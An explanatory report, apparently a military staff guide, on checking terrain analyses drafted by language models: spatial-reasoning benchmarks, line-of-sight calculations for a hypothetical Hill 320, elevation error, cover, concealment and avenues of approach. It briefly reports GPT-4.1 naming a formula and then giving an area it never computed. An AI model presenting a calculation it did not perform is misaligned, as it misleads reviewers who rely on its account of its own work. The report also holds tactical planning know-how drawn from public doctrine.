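The average scores give anyone running a small model on a laptop in the field reason for caution. On bearings, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% and the smallest Qwen model 45.1%. A staff therefore can't infer much about its own model from the best model's result.

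Very high scores also need to be interpreted for military use. The shortest distance in the test is 50 km, and the shortest line for a bearing is 100 km. Truong and colleagues describe their numerical scores as 100% minus the average percentage error, but they also list tolerances of 5° for a bearing and 5 km or 5%, whichever is larger, for a distance. Over 4 km, an error of 5° puts the bridge about 350 m to one side. The arithmetic is no harder at short range, but it depends on small differences between long numbers, so rounding affects the result more.

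Converting coordinates is harder than measuring between them, and it matters more to soldiers than to most people because military grid references are based on the Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM) map projection. When asked to convert the coordinates of Ngong, in Kenya, to UTM, GPT-4.1 put the town about 25 km too far east and dropped a digit from the northing. The missing digit is easy to spot, but the 25 km error is not, because the wrong easting looks just like a correct one.

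Models sometimes describe a calculation they don't carry out. When asked for the area of a four-sided region in Australia, GPT-4.1 named a suitable formula and then gave an "approximate" result of 2.2 million square kilometres, about six times the true figure. A reviewer who sees the right method still has to look for the intermediate numbers.

The skill is fairly recent. *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier on map questions, with the relevant facts supplied as text. On 47 questions about straight-line distance, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 51% right without a calculator and 85% with one. GPSBench uses different questions, so comparing the two sets of scores gives only a rough measure of progress, but the models of late 2025 clearly need the calculator less.

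A correct calculation doesn't help if the model made up the inputs. Suppose a model calculates the distance from a hill to a bridge using positions it recalled with errors like those in Innsbruck. If each position is off by 300 m, a 4 km distance could be wrong by as much as 600 m, even with perfect arithmetic. The reviewer should therefore ask where the two positions came from before checking the calculation.

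### Layout in words

A model can also get directions wrong when it works from words alone. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by asking for the direction between 14 pairs of cities, ten times each. GPT-4 was right 86% of the time on seven ordinary pairs and 33% of the time on seven pairs chosen because psychologists would expect people to get them wrong.

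Most of these pairs tested for hierarchical bias, the habit of judging where a place is from the larger region that contains it. San Diego is east of Reno, but people conclude that it is west because they know California is west of Nevada. GPT-4 got the direction from San Diego to Reno right twice in ten tries. All three models got the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto wrong every time, mostly answering "northeast". Toronto is slightly farther south than Portland, although Canada is mostly north of the United States.

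Two pairs of cities tested for alignment bias, in which people treat two regions as being at the same latitude when they aren't. Europe lies largely north of the United States. Rome is slightly farther north than Philadelphia, and Monaco is farther north than Chicago. Every model got both pairs wrong every time.

Portland–Toronto and the two transatlantic pairs are weaker evidence than they look. Fulman and colleagues judge direction by latitude, but over thousands of kilometres "direction" can also mean the initial compass heading of the shortest route, which is how GPSBench defines its bearings. By that definition, the route from Portland to Toronto starts at about 78°, a little north of due east, and the routes from Rome to Philadelphia and from Monaco to Chicago start towards the northwest. The models usually gave the answer that fits this definition in each case.

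Leaving out these three pairs raises GPT-4's score on the bias-prone questions from 33% to 58% (23 of 40). That is still well below 86%, so the bias doesn't disappear, and the San Diego answer is wrong by either definition. But the result comes from a handful of city pairs and a 2023 model.

GPSBench has a similar problem in a task where models choose between north, south, east and west. In one sample question, the model must give the direction from a point in East Africa to a point in Portugal. The correct answer is listed as "west", although the benchmark's own bearing formula gives about 321°, which is closer to north. This could help explain why GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on bearings but only 70.7% on picking a direction from the same kind of coordinates.

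At 4 km the two definitions agree, so a terrain reviewer can ignore the difference. But the tendency behind the errors may carry over to that scale. If most of a district lies west of a river, a model could place all its villages on the west bank, even one that is actually on the east bank.

Rotation bias seems even more relevant to terrain. *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, on Heidelberg University's GIScience blog, defines it as the tendency to line features up with the main compass directions. People picture the San Francisco Bay Area as running north to south, when it runs northwest to southeast, so they misjudge the directions between its towns. A draft with the same bias could describe a northwest-to-southeast river as running north to south, and then put crossings and villages on the wrong side of each other.

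**Reasoning from stated relations.** Newer models do much better when the prompt contains everything they need. *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?* (Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, dating from December 2024 to May 2025, that work through intermediate steps before they answer. A typical question says that region x is north of y and y is west of z, and asks where x could lie relative to z. There were 81 such combinations, and some had more than one right answer.

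OpenAI's o3 scored 99.7% when the prompt included the formal definitions of the directions and 21% when it didn't. The formal system defines directions by drawing a box around each region, so a model that uses the everyday meanings will often give different answers even if it doesn't confuse north with west. A staff should therefore define its terms. If a prompt says only that woods stand "beside" a road, the model could take that to mean 10 m away or 500 m away, and the reviewer may assume something else.

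o3 did about as well on topological relations, which describe whether two areas touch, overlap or contain each other. It scored 99.6% with the definitions, and 99.4% when Gardelakos and colleagues replaced the names of the relations with neutral labels. On compass directions, however, the same replacement cut its score to 63%, so part of its success there depended on familiar words.

In *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, Ji, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a different task. They gave models the coordinates of two features, which could be points, lines or areas, and asked whether one crossed, touched or contained the other. GPT-4 did best of the three models tested, scoring a little over 66%. A terrain draft depends on the same kind of judgment when it states that a road runs through a wood rather than along its edge. GPT-4 is much older than o3, so the gap between 66% and 99%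 may be due as much to the model's age as to the difficulty of the task.

Relating three places, as in "A low ridge lies between the hill and the bridge," seems to be harder for models than relating two. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli et al., 2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B, which answered 52 to 63% of simple questions correctly but fewer than 35% of questions about relations among three places. Larger models would presumably do better, but if a staff has to run a small model on its own hardware, it is worth checking statements in a draft that use the word "between."

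A sentence about three features can also be wrong in more than one way. It may name a ridge that doesn't exist or put a real one on the wrong side of a hill. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) presents a test called MentalMap that scores invented places separately from relations that the model has reversed. The distinction is useful to a reviewer too, because checking against a list of place names will catch an invented village but not a real one placed on the wrong bank of a river.

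On MapEval's 300 text questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for the highest score among models, at 66%. The better of two human testers scored 87%. No model got more than half of the questions about planning trips with several stops right.

Twenty of the test's questions may matter more for terrain than the rest, because the supplied text didn't contain enough information to answer them and the right response was to say so. In a text-only draft, "the packet doesn't give the height of the ridge" is often the most useful sentence possible. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly said that information was missing 85% of the time, the human testers 65%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o only 40%. Twenty questions are too few to rank the models with any confidence, and all of the models are from 2024.

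### Missing facts or poor spatial reasoning?

Colonel Bell attributed the poor tactical planning he saw to language models not really understanding three-dimensional space. The tests could instead mean that the models reason fairly well but lack the facts. A staff can supply missing facts, but if the reasoning is at fault, it should keep models away from spatial questions altogether.

*Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) separates recalling a location from working it out more cleanly than the other studies here. It tested three open models from 2024 on 1,000 places from Wikipedia. When given a place's name and country and asked for its coordinates, the models were wrong by 215 to 326 km on average. The second task replaced the name with a description, such as "about midway between" two towns, and supplied the coordinates of the places mentioned. The models had to draw a box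 around the unnamed place, and the centre of the box was wrong by 36 to 92 km on average.

A few wild guesses can inflate averages like these, but the pattern held for all three models. Qwen2.5-72B was the worst of the three at recalling locations and the best at working them out, which is hard to explain if both tasks depend on a single understanding of space. Even when working locations out, the models drew boxes that overlapped poorly with the true ones, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They could find roughly where a place was without getting its size or outline right, and a judgment about a wood or a valley usually needs both its location and its extent.

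Truong and colleagues added coordinates to questions that had contained only place names. GPT-4.1 improved from 76% to 82% on 66 MapEval questions, and from 41% to 64% on 22 questions about directions between cities. With coordinates, it correctly answered all ten questions on hierarchical bias, including the one about Portland and Toronto, and all four on alignment. These results come from one model and a small number of questions, and the benefit was uneven. GPT-4.1 got all four questions about rotation bias and all four about another bias wrong, with or without coordinates.

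That failure is puzzling, because GPT-4.1 scored 97.5% on GPSBench's bearing calculations. Truong and colleagues attribute it to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. GPT-4.1 may also have produced a learned answer without using the numbers it had. In the earlier study by Fulman and colleagues, GPT-4 similarly printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but gave a direction that didn't match their latitudes. Supplying the facts may therefore not be enough unless the prompt also tells the model to calculate from them and show the result.

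Training can also improve one ability without the other. When Truong and colleagues trained a Qwen model on their own questions, its average score rose by 4.3 percentage points on calculation but fell by 1.6 on geographic knowledge. The changes on single tasks were much larger, and not all of them followed this pattern. For example, its score on bearings fell by 12.3 points. A staff that buys a model specially trained in map arithmetic can't assume that its geographic knowledge has improved too.

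These results suggest that at least some models can reason about space. When a strong 2025 model gives a wrong distance or direction, the cause is more likely to be missing or invented facts than bad geometry. With smaller and older models, it could be either.

The word "three-dimensional" in Bell's remark is harder to judge. GPSBench, *Coordinates from Context* and the tests of direction use only two-dimensional positions, the Austrian study tests heights one at a time, and none of them combines positions with heights. A proper test would be to give a current model the positions and heights of a hill, a ridge and a bridge, and ask whether an observer on the hill can see the bridge.

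## Checking observation, fields of fire, cover and concealment

A reviewer who has three heights and two distances can use a pocket calculator to work out whether an observer on Hill 320 can see the bridge. The same calculation shows how accurate the heights must be for the answer to be reliable. Fields of fire, cover and concealment also depend on sight lines, but the calculation leaves out details of the ground, vegetation and weather that affect them.

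### Lines of sight and dead space

The U.S. Army recommends mapping a position's dead space and intervisibility lines to show what can be seen from it. An intervisibility line marks the greatest range at which an observer or sensor can keep something in view. One position can have several, because the view may end at a crest and resume where the ground rises back into sight. The lines shift whenever the observer moves. The statement "Hill 320 provides observation of the bridge" doesn't identify the point on the hill where the line of sight starts.

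An older Army lesson, *Observation and fields of fire*, lists radios, radars, jammers and direct-fire weapons among the systems that need line of sight. A draft that is wrong about a ridge may therefore also be wrong about where the radios work and what the weapons can hit.

A GIS tests a line of sight by building a height profile of the ground beneath it. Esri's *How Geodesic Viewshed works* describes how ArcGIS, a widely used GIS, does this. The software draws a straight line from the observer to the target and divides it into steps one grid cell long. At each step, it estimates the ground height from the nearest cells and subtracts it from the height of the line. The target is visible only if the result is positive at every step, so a single high point hides it. On a grid with 30 m cells, a 4 km line takes about 130 steps. Repeating the test for every cell around the observer produces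 a viewshed, a map of what is visible from that position.

### The Hill 320 calculation

By hand, it is enough to test the obstacles most likely to block the line. Suppose the observer's eye is 2 m above the summit of Hill 320, at 322 m. The bridge deck is at 300 m, and the top of a vehicle on it is at 302 m. The bridge is 4 km away, and the ridge crosses the line 2.5 km from the hill. An Army surveying course, in *Correction for the Earth's Curvature and Refraction*, gives a method for finding how far a line passes above or below an obstruction. Slightly rearranged, it is:

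> clearance = H − (H − T) × a ÷ (a + b) − 0.0676 × a × b − R

H is the height of the observer's eye, T is the height of the top of the target, and R is the height of the top of the ridge, all in metres. The distance from the observer to the ridge is a, and the distance from the ridge to the target is b, both in kilometres.

The line falls 20 m over 4 km, so at the ridge it has fallen 12.5 m, to 309.5 m. The term with 0.0676 corrects for the earth's curvature, which makes the ground between the two ends bulge upwards, and for refraction, the slight bending of light in the air, which offsets about a seventh of the bulge. Here the correction is 0.25 m, so the line passes the ridge at about 309 m. If the ridge is bare and 300 m high, the clearance is about 9 m, and the observer can see the vehicle.

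The correction is much larger at longer ranges, reaching 27 m halfway along a 40 km line. It also differs between light and radio waves, because radio waves bend more. GDAL, a free mapping software library, uses a refraction coefficient of 1/7 for visible light and lists 0.25 to 0.325 for radio. Esri's *How Line Of Sight works* gives a default of 0.13 for light, which changes the Hill 320 result by less than a centimetre.

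Trees affect the line of sight far more. If the ridge has 10 m trees on it, the line passes about 0.75 m below their tops and the vehicle is hidden. The draft's phrase "a low ridge" could describe either the bare ridge or the wooded one, but the vehicle is visible only over the bare one.

The wooded case is close enough that small differences in height would change the result. A lorry 3.5 m tall would just show above the trees. The original 2 m vehicle would also just show if the observer climbed about 2 m higher, perhaps onto the roof of a truck. For anything level with the bridge deck, the dead space would extend about 700 m beyond the bridge.

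In the U.S. Army's example, dead space lies behind terrain that is "level with or higher than" the defender's position. The wooded ridge is 12 m below the observer's eye, but it still hides the bridge.

The ridge may not be the only obstacle. Huss and Pumar (1997), in *Effect of Database Errors on Intervisibility Estimation*, note that a height error of half a metre 100 m from the observer grows to 50 m at a range of 10 km. At the bridge it would be 20 m. A hedge on the summit, or a broad hilltop that hides the lower slopes, could block the view as completely as the ridge, and the draft mentions neither.

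By comparison, the ridge's exact distance hardly matters here. The line falls only 5 m per kilometre, so misplacing the ridge by 300 m along it changes the clearance by 1.5 m. On a steep line from a mountain into a valley, the same error could change it by tens of metres.

### How height errors affect the answer

An error in the ridge's height changes the clearance by the same amount. An error in the bridge's height changes it by 62.5% of the error, and one in the hill's height by 37.5%, because the ridge is closer to the bridge than to the hill. If the three errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the clearance is s times the square root of 1² + 0.625² + 0.375², or about 1.24s.

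A realistic value of s depends on the source. Copernicus, a free global elevation model, comes from radar satellite data collected between 2010 and 2015. ESA's *Copernicus Digital Elevation Model* (2019) lists the error in that data as under 4 m at 90% of points, which means an s of about 2.4 m if the errors follow a normal distribution. Independent tests can find larger errors. *Global DEMs vary from one to another* (2022) compared Copernicus with more than 240,000 satellite laser measurements over five areas of China and found a root-mean-square error of 6.73 m.

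The table applies several values of s to Hill 320. It assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, that only the ridge could block the line, and that nobody can see through the trees.

| Typical height error (s) | Chance that the vehicle is visible over a bare ridge | Chance with 10 m trees on the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m (Copernicus, stated accuracy) | more than 99% | 40% |
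| 5 m | 93% | 45% |
| 6.7 m (Copernicus, measured in China) | 87% | 46% |
| 100 m | 53% | about 50% |

The reviewer needs heights accurate to about 6 m to be 90% sure that the vehicle is visible over a bare ridge. An error of 100 m makes the calculation little better than chance, and the scatter that Abbasi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o in Austria was more than three times as large. If heights that inaccurate were the only ones available, the draft's claim that the ridge "does not interfere with observation" would be a guess.

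When the ridge has trees on it, better elevation data hardly help. The odds of a clear line of sight stay near even because the line passes so close to the treetops, so a photograph of the ridge would be more useful than a more accurate elevation grid.

The three height errors may not be independent. If a source lists the hill, the ridge and the bridge all 50 m too low, the view between them doesn't change. If each pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, the clearance error shrinks from 1.24s to 1.24s × √(1 − ρ).

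Errors must be very highly correlated before a bad source becomes usable. With s = 100 m and a correlation of 0.9, the clearance error is still 39 m, and the chance of seeing the vehicle over a bare ridge rises only from 53% to 59%. Matching the accuracy of independent 5 m errors would require a correlation of 0.9975.

Errors in elevation grids tend to be similar at neighbouring points. Darnell et al. (2008) cite several studies of this pattern, and others in which the errors grow with slope. Huss and Pumar knew of no published figures for how far this correlation extends but, based on informal studies, they thought it dropped to about 37% over 1 to 2 km. If it declines exponentially and reaches that level at 1.2 km, the value they used, the clearance error for Hill 320 falls from 1.24s to about 1.05s. At s = 5 m, this raises the chance of seeing the vehicle over a bare ridge from 93% to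 96%.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for language models. The points in the Austrian study are 10 km apart, more than twice the distance from Hill 320 to the bridge, and Abbasi and colleagues don't report how closely errors at neighbouring points agree. The nearest thing to a height profile drawn by a model is in *GPT4GEO*, where Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the heights of ten equally spaced points along each of three lines through the Alps and northern Italy. They compared the profiles with Copernicus by eye and concluded that GPT-4 had a good sense of the region's relief, but that its heights were not very accurate and changed with the wording of the prompt. The coordinates in their sample prompt are about 37 km apart, so the profile can show where the Alps begin but would miss any ridge between a hill and a bridge 4 km away.

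Even an error shared equally by all three heights no longer cancels out if one height comes from a better source. This is likely with summits. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the heights of the world's 300 tallest mountains with an average error of 0.07%, and Hill 320 has its height in its name. Suppose a model has Hill 320 right but places both the ridge and the bridge 114 m too low, which was GPT-4o's average error in Austria. The calculated clearance is then 43 m too large, so a ridge that rises 30 m above the line of sight would appear to be 13 m below it. A reviewer who combines a surveyed summit height with recalled heights for everything else can therefore get a worse answer than if all three heights had been wrong by the same amount.

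### How far to trust a computed line of sight

A visibility calculation from the geospatial cell is far better evidence than a language model's memory, but it can still be wrong. A common problem is that the analyst doesn't know what the elevation grid measures. EGNOS's *Guide on Copernicus DEM GLO-30 for Flight Procedure Design* (2025) describes Copernicus as a surface model that includes buildings and vegetation. An analyst who reads 300 m for the ridge from it and adds 10 m for trees may be counting the trees twice.

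FABDEM, a version of Copernicus with forests and buildings removed, has the opposite problem: the analyst must add the trees back. It is closer to the true ground, though. *Super-resolved digital terrain models for GEDI geolocation correction* (2026) cites a test over 12 areas in which removing the trees cut the average error in forests from 5.15 m to 2.88 m. Older data can be harder to interpret. Huss and Pumar explain that heights taken from aerial photographs of a wood may represent the ground, the treetops or something in between. If the analyst doesn't know which, a map of the woods doesn't help. The radar data were recorded between 2010 and 2015, and since then somebody may have felled the trees, or a young plantation may have grown by several metres.

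The software's default settings also affect the result. Esri's line-of-sight tool places the observer one unit above the ground and the target on the surface, while GDAL places the observer at 2 m and the target at zero. The clearance over the bare ridge would be 7.6 m with Esri's defaults and 8.0 m with GDAL's, compared with 9.2 m for the 2 m vehicle. The difference doesn't matter here, but it could reverse the answer in a closer case, so a battalion officer who requests a calculation should specify both heights. GDAL can also report how tall an object would have to be for the observer to see it, which is more useful than "not visible". For the wooded ridge, that height would be about 3.2 m above the bridge deck.

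Huss and Pumar modelled how errors in the grid affect viewsheds. They used a 100 m grid of central California, with one observer in the mountains and one on rolling ground, and targets 60 m above the ground up to 25 km away. With errors of up to 15 m at 90% of points, only 73% of the places the software marked as visible from the mountain site would really be visible, and 79% from the rolling ground. But at least 99% of the places it marked as hidden would really be hidden.

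The difference arises because a single high point anywhere along a line can block the view. Random errors are therefore likely to produce an obstruction somewhere along a clear line, but they clear a blocked line only if they remove every obstruction without adding a new one. When Huss and Pumar doubled the error to 30 m, the figure for visible places fell to 52% at the mountain site and 20% on the rolling ground, where sight lines run close to the surface for long distances.

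These results come from a simulation with an assumed pattern of errors, and Huss and Pumar called for field tests. Later work with better data supports the general direction of the results. *Impact of input data (in)accuracy on overestimation of visible area* (Lagner, Klouček and Šímová, 2018) compared viewsheds from ordinary map data with those from laser surveys at 104 locations and found that less accurate data exaggerate the visible area.

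A computed "hidden" is thus usually stronger evidence than a computed "visible". But the 99% is an average over whole landscapes, where most hidden ground lies well below the line of sight. It doesn't apply to borderline cases such as the wooded ridge, where Copernicus heights still leave a 40 to 46% chance that the vehicle is visible.

A "hidden" result also applies to only one observer position. In one of Huss and Pumar's experiments, moving the observer to the next grid point, at the same height, cut the predicted visible area by 75%. Soldiers move around to find the best view, so the draft's claim about Hill 320 could still be true even if the software shows the bridge as hidden from the summit. The geospatial cell should test several positions on the side of the hill facing the bridge before anyone rejects the claim.

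Some software can estimate the probability that a target is visible instead of giving a yes or no. ArcGIS has an optional setting that tests many sight lines to each target and adds a separate random error at every step along each line. Real errors tend to be similar at neighbouring points. Treating them as independent gives the line too many chances to hit a false bump, so the setting probably understates the chance of a clear view. Kidner (2001) found that simulating errors improved visibility predictions by up to 18% on a model of the bare ground but made them worse on models that already included surface features. The simulated errors may have compensated for missing trees and buildings. If so, a staff would do better to add the trees to its data than random noise.

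### What an observer can see and hit at 4 km

An observer with a clear line of sight may still not notice the target. *Uncertainty in visibility* (Leenders, van Oijen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 publications on the subject and separates the probability that nothing blocks the line from how clearly the observer can make out the target. That clarity depends on distance, haze, glare, and the target's size and background. Most studies of where to place observers ignore clarity and treat everything as either visible or not.

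The review includes field experiments by Fábrega-Álvarez and Parcero-Oubiña on how far away people can make out a person in a landscape. Observers could detect a figure at 2,100 to 2,550 m and recognise it as human at about 1,000 to 1,250 m. By these measurements, a sentry on Hill 320 without binoculars would not notice a soldier walking across the bridge, even over a bare ridge on a clear day. A column of trucks would be much easier to see. The draft should therefore state what the observer is supposed to see and with what equipment.

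At 4 km, rifles and machine guns on the hill can't reach the bridge. An observer there could still direct artillery onto it, which requires a clear view but not a direct-fire weapon. The doctrinal heading pairs "observation" with "fields of fire", but they are separate claims, and a draft that includes fields of fire needs to name a weapon and its range.

A field of fire also depends on the ground at its far end. The U.S. Army describes the ideal field of fire as an open area where the enemy is visible and has no protection out to the weapon's maximum effective range. A stone parapet on the bridge or a ditch beside the road would weaken the field of fire but would not appear in a visibility calculation.

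### Cover and concealment

The dead space that the observer on Hill 320 can't see into helps a force on the other side of the ridge. In the U.S. Army's example, masked ground provides both cover from the defender's direct fire and concealment from the defender's observation. Both apply only to that defender. A mortar can drop shells behind the ridge, and an observer on another hill or a drone overhead may have a clear view. A terrain analysis should therefore specify which weapon any claimed cover protects against and which sensor any claimed concealment works against.

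The U.S. Army's examples of cover are ditches, caves, riverbanks, shell craters, walls and folds in the ground, while its examples of concealment include trees, tall grass, crops and fog. The sentence "the woods offer cover and concealment" in a model's output therefore contains two claims, and evidence of leaves supports only the claim about concealment.

Soldiers often find cover in folds in the ground that are too small to appear in elevation data. In the U.S. Army's sample terrain effects matrix for flat desert, runoffs and cuts average 5 to 10 feet deep and 20 feet wide, and they interrupt observation and fields of fire. A 30 m grid cell is about five times as wide as such a cut. The depth, 1.5 to 3 m, is no greater than ordinary errors in the grid, so a viewshed could show open ground where a platoon could crawl forward unseen. Leenders and colleagues note that elevation data usually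 omit both this "micro-terrain" and vegetation.

Written descriptions often miss small terrain features too. A travel guide or a country study may mention a gorge, but few writers record a shallow ditch beside an unnamed road. If a text-only draft describes such a ditch and the packet doesn't mention it, the reviewer should ask where the detail came from. The opposite error is harder to spot, since a draft may call a plain "open, with no cover" only because the sources didn't describe any.

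How well a wood hides a company depends on how much vegetation lies between the soldiers and the observer. In many of the models that Leenders and colleagues review, the chance of an unbroken line of sight is e^(−kx), where x is the distance through the vegetation and k depends on its density and the size of its leaves, branches and trunks. If 10 m of a wood blocks half of all sight lines, 20 m blocks three-quarters and 50 m about 97%. A company would be well hidden 50 m inside such a wood but poorly hidden at its edge. The draft's phrase "the woods beside the road" gives neither the density nor the depth.

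The same rule applies to the wooded ridge. The earlier calculation treated its trees as solid, but the sight line passes through the top metre of the crowns, which may be thin. In winter an observer might see movement on the bridge through bare branches. The software rarely accounts for season. Leenders and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Bartie and colleagues as one of the few in which the transparency of trees changes over the year.

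Trunks and undergrowth block the view into a wood from the road, but a drone looks down through the crowns. Tall trees with little undergrowth can hide a company from the drone but leave it visible from the road, while dense scrub can do the reverse. To check concealment from the air, a reviewer needs to know what share of the ground the crowns cover. Airborne laser surveys can provide this figure, but a map that only marks the area as wooded does not.

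Thermal sights detect differences in temperature, so concealment from them depends partly on the time of day. The U.S. Army describes thermal crossover, which normally happens twice a day, when a vehicle and the ground around it are so close in temperature that thermal sights can't pick it out. A vehicle hidden then may stand out an hour later without having moved. There is little data on how well vegetation hides people from these sensors. Leenders and colleagues discuss one study in which thermal devices detect infiltrators with a probability that depends on the type of vegetation, but the study doesn't explain how the values were chosen.

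All this makes claim 8 in the Hill 320 paragraph, that the woods can hide a company, harder to confirm than claim 6, that an observer can see the bridge. Elevation data and a note about trees on the ridge may settle claim 6, but even a recent aerial photograph may not show the undergrowth that matters for claim 8. A better draft of claim 8 would read: "In summer, the woods can hide a company on foot from the road if it stays at least 50 m inside. Concealment from drones and thermal sights is unknown." A patrol could test the first sentence by sending one soldier into the trees while another watches from the road.

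## Checking obstacles, avenues of approach and key terrain

A line of sight depends on a few heights and distances, but whether a battalion can drive through the valley north of Hill 320 depends on its vehicles and on the slope, soil, trees, water and bridges at every point along the route. Army staffs assess these factors in a set order, from classifying the terrain to ranking the avenues of approach. A reviewer can follow the same order to find where a claim about a valley could be wrong.

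### From ground to avenues of approach

The staff first grades the ground for a particular kind of force. On unrestricted ground, the force can move in combat formation without help. On restricted ground, vehicles have to zigzag or take detours, so they struggle to maintain speed or change formation. On severely restricted ground, engineers must improve the route, or the force must leave formation and move slowly in column.

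The U.S. Army publishes thresholds for mechanised or armoured forces, shown here with lengths in rounded metric units.

| Property | Unrestricted | Restricted | Severely restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | under 30% | 30–45% | over 45% |
| Stream depth | under 0.6 m | 0.6–1.2 m | over 1.2 m |
| Current | no figure | under 1.5 m/s | over 1.5 m/s |
| Stream width | under 1.5 m | within the length of a vehicle-launched bridge | beyond that length |
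| Tree spacing | over 6 m | under 6 m | under 6 m |
| Trunk diameter | under 5 cm | 5–15 cm | over 15 cm |
| Typical speed, unopposed | 24 km/h | 16 km/h | 1 km/h |

These figures don't apply to soldiers on foot, and the Army tells analysts to use them only when they have no better or more timely information. The table also has no row for soil, so a valley floor can meet the figures for slope, water and trees and still be a bog.

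The thresholds are public, and the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists a table with the same title among its movement planning factors. A model may therefore reproduce them correctly, but it still needs the slope of the particular hillside to apply them.

Mistakes can also come from confusing percent slope with degrees. Percent slope is the number of metres the ground rises over 100 m of horizontal distance, so 30% is about 17° and 45% is about 24°. A draft that changes "30%" to "30 degrees" describes a 58% slope, which is severely restricted terrain.

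The two tree measurements can give conflicting ratings. In a mature wood with 8 m gaps and trunks 40 cm thick, the spacing rates as unrestricted but the trunk thickness rates as severely restricted. A vehicle might be able to drive between the trees, but the U.S. Army warns that smaller trees or brush often fill such gaps. Large tracked vehicles can push small trees over, but the fallen trees tend to pile up and block the vehicles behind.

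Once the staff has graded the ground, it looks for mobility corridors wide enough for a unit to move in formation. It sorts them by the size of unit they can hold and groups neighbouring corridors into avenues of approach. Under the U.S. Army's 1994 intelligence manual, *FM 34-130*, a staff normally looks for corridors for units two levels below its own command and groups them into avenues for units one level below. A brigade staff would therefore look for company corridors and group them into battalion avenues.

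The current manual gives typical corridor widths for a mechanised force and the greatest distance between corridors in the same avenue. The last column of the table, calculated as explained below, shows how much of a corridor drawn 300 m too far to one side would still overlap the true one.

| Unit | Typical corridor width | Greatest distance between corridors in one avenue | Overlap after a 300 m sideways error |
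|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 6 km | no figure | 95% |
| Brigade | 3 km | 10 km | 90% |
| Battalion | 1.5 km | 6 km | 80% |
| Company | 500 m | 2 km | 40% |

The U.S. Army describes these distances as approximate. An avenue can include severely restricted ground between its corridors, so a steep wood in the middle of a valley doesn't rule out the valley as an avenue of approach. The reviewer has to find out whether enough open ground runs past the wood.

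Finally, the staff ranks the avenues. It considers how easily a force could move along each one, how much the ground would confine it to narrow columns, whether roads could carry its supplies, and whether the avenue gives access to the objective, key terrain and neighbouring avenues. The 1994 manual adds concealment, cover and observation. It also warns that most engineer detachments don't know enough about tactics to evaluate the avenues alone, so intelligence officers should do it. A language model's training text probably covers tactics well, but without the engineers' data the model has little to apply that knowledge to.

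### How one bad kilometre changes the answer

A draft can describe a valley correctly but wrongly call it an avenue of approach. Suppose a valley is 12 km long, mostly 2 km wide, and covered in firm, gently sloping pasture. At one point the river bends against the hillside and leaves only 400 m of dry ground. "A broad, open valley" is a fair description, but that stretch is too narrow for a typical company corridor, let alone a battalion's.

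A short stretch of bad ground can also cause a long delay. At the speeds in the Army's table, armoured vehicles cover 12 km of unrestricted ground in 30 minutes. If one of those kilometres is severely restricted, the journey takes about 88 minutes.

Wet farmland is an easy obstacle to miss because a description such as "flat fields on both sides of the road" sounds harmless and can be accurate all year, even if vehicles can cross the fields for only part of it. According to the U.S. Army, wheeled vehicles and some tracked ones can't cross flooded paddy fields, but may be able to cross them when they are drained and dry, or frozen. Clay absorbs water slowly but takes a long time to dry, so a clay slope may still be impassable after the rain has stopped. In the Arctic, vehicles usually move best in winter, and the spring thaw makes large areas impossible to cross.

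If the force has to stay on a road, the weakest bridge limits how heavy its vehicles can be. The U.S. Marine Corps' *ATP 3-34.81/MCWP 3-17.4* (2016), an engineer reconnaissance manual, applies this rule even where the road could carry more. A route with four bridges of load class 80 and one of class 40 is a class 40 route. The usual calculation assumes that a bridge is in good condition, and engineers have to lower the class by judgment if they find rot, rust or battle damage. A bridge class in the planning packet may therefore be too high if somebody calculated it before a flood or a bombardment.

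Small doubts about each part of a route add up. If a draft has a 95% chance of being right about each kilometre of a 12 km valley, and the errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of being right about all twelve. Real errors probably cluster, and a force can sometimes drive around a bad spot, so the chance of getting through could be better. But a reviewer who finds no fault with a general description of the valley still knows little about its worst part.

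Drafts can also make the opposite mistake and call ground impassable when a determined enemy could cross it. In the 1994 manual, "severely restricted" means that movement is impractical, not impossible, and units in column on roads generally have little trouble crossing such ground. The manual adds that forces have often achieved surprise by crossing supposedly impassable terrain. A commander who leaves a flank unguarded because a draft calls the ground there impassable is taking a serious risk, so "impassable" needs as much checking as "avenue of approach".

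### A 300 m error and a 500 m corridor

If a model places the centre line of a company corridor 300 m to one side, about the models' error for the monument in Innsbruck, a company following that line would be 50 m outside the true corridor, perhaps in a marsh, because the corridor extends only 250 m from its centre. The same error matters much less to a division, whose corridor would still overlap the true one by 95%.

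The width can also be wrong, because it depends on the positions of two edges. If each edge has a typical error of 300 m, and the errors are independent and equally likely in every direction, the width also has a typical error of 300 m. The estimated width of a 500 m corridor would then be within 100 m of the true width only about one time in four. If both edges are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the width is right but the corridor is in the wrong place.

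The edges of a corridor are usually features such as treelines and stream banks, which few people write about. A model's errors in locating them are probably larger than for a monument in a city center. The positions of a company's corridor, and probably a battalion's, therefore need to come from a map or a patrol.

### The stream

Claim 10 in the Hill 320 paragraph is that "the stream is fordable". To check it, a reviewer has to know what will cross. *Table 1-3. Trafficability of Fords*, from an Army engineering course, gives a maximum depth of 0.75 m for trucks, 1 m for light tanks and soldiers on foot, and 1.05 m for medium tanks. If the stream is 0.9 m deep, tanks and infantry can ford it, but the trucks that carry their fuel can't. If rain raises the water by 20 cm, only tanks with deep-water fording kits can cross.

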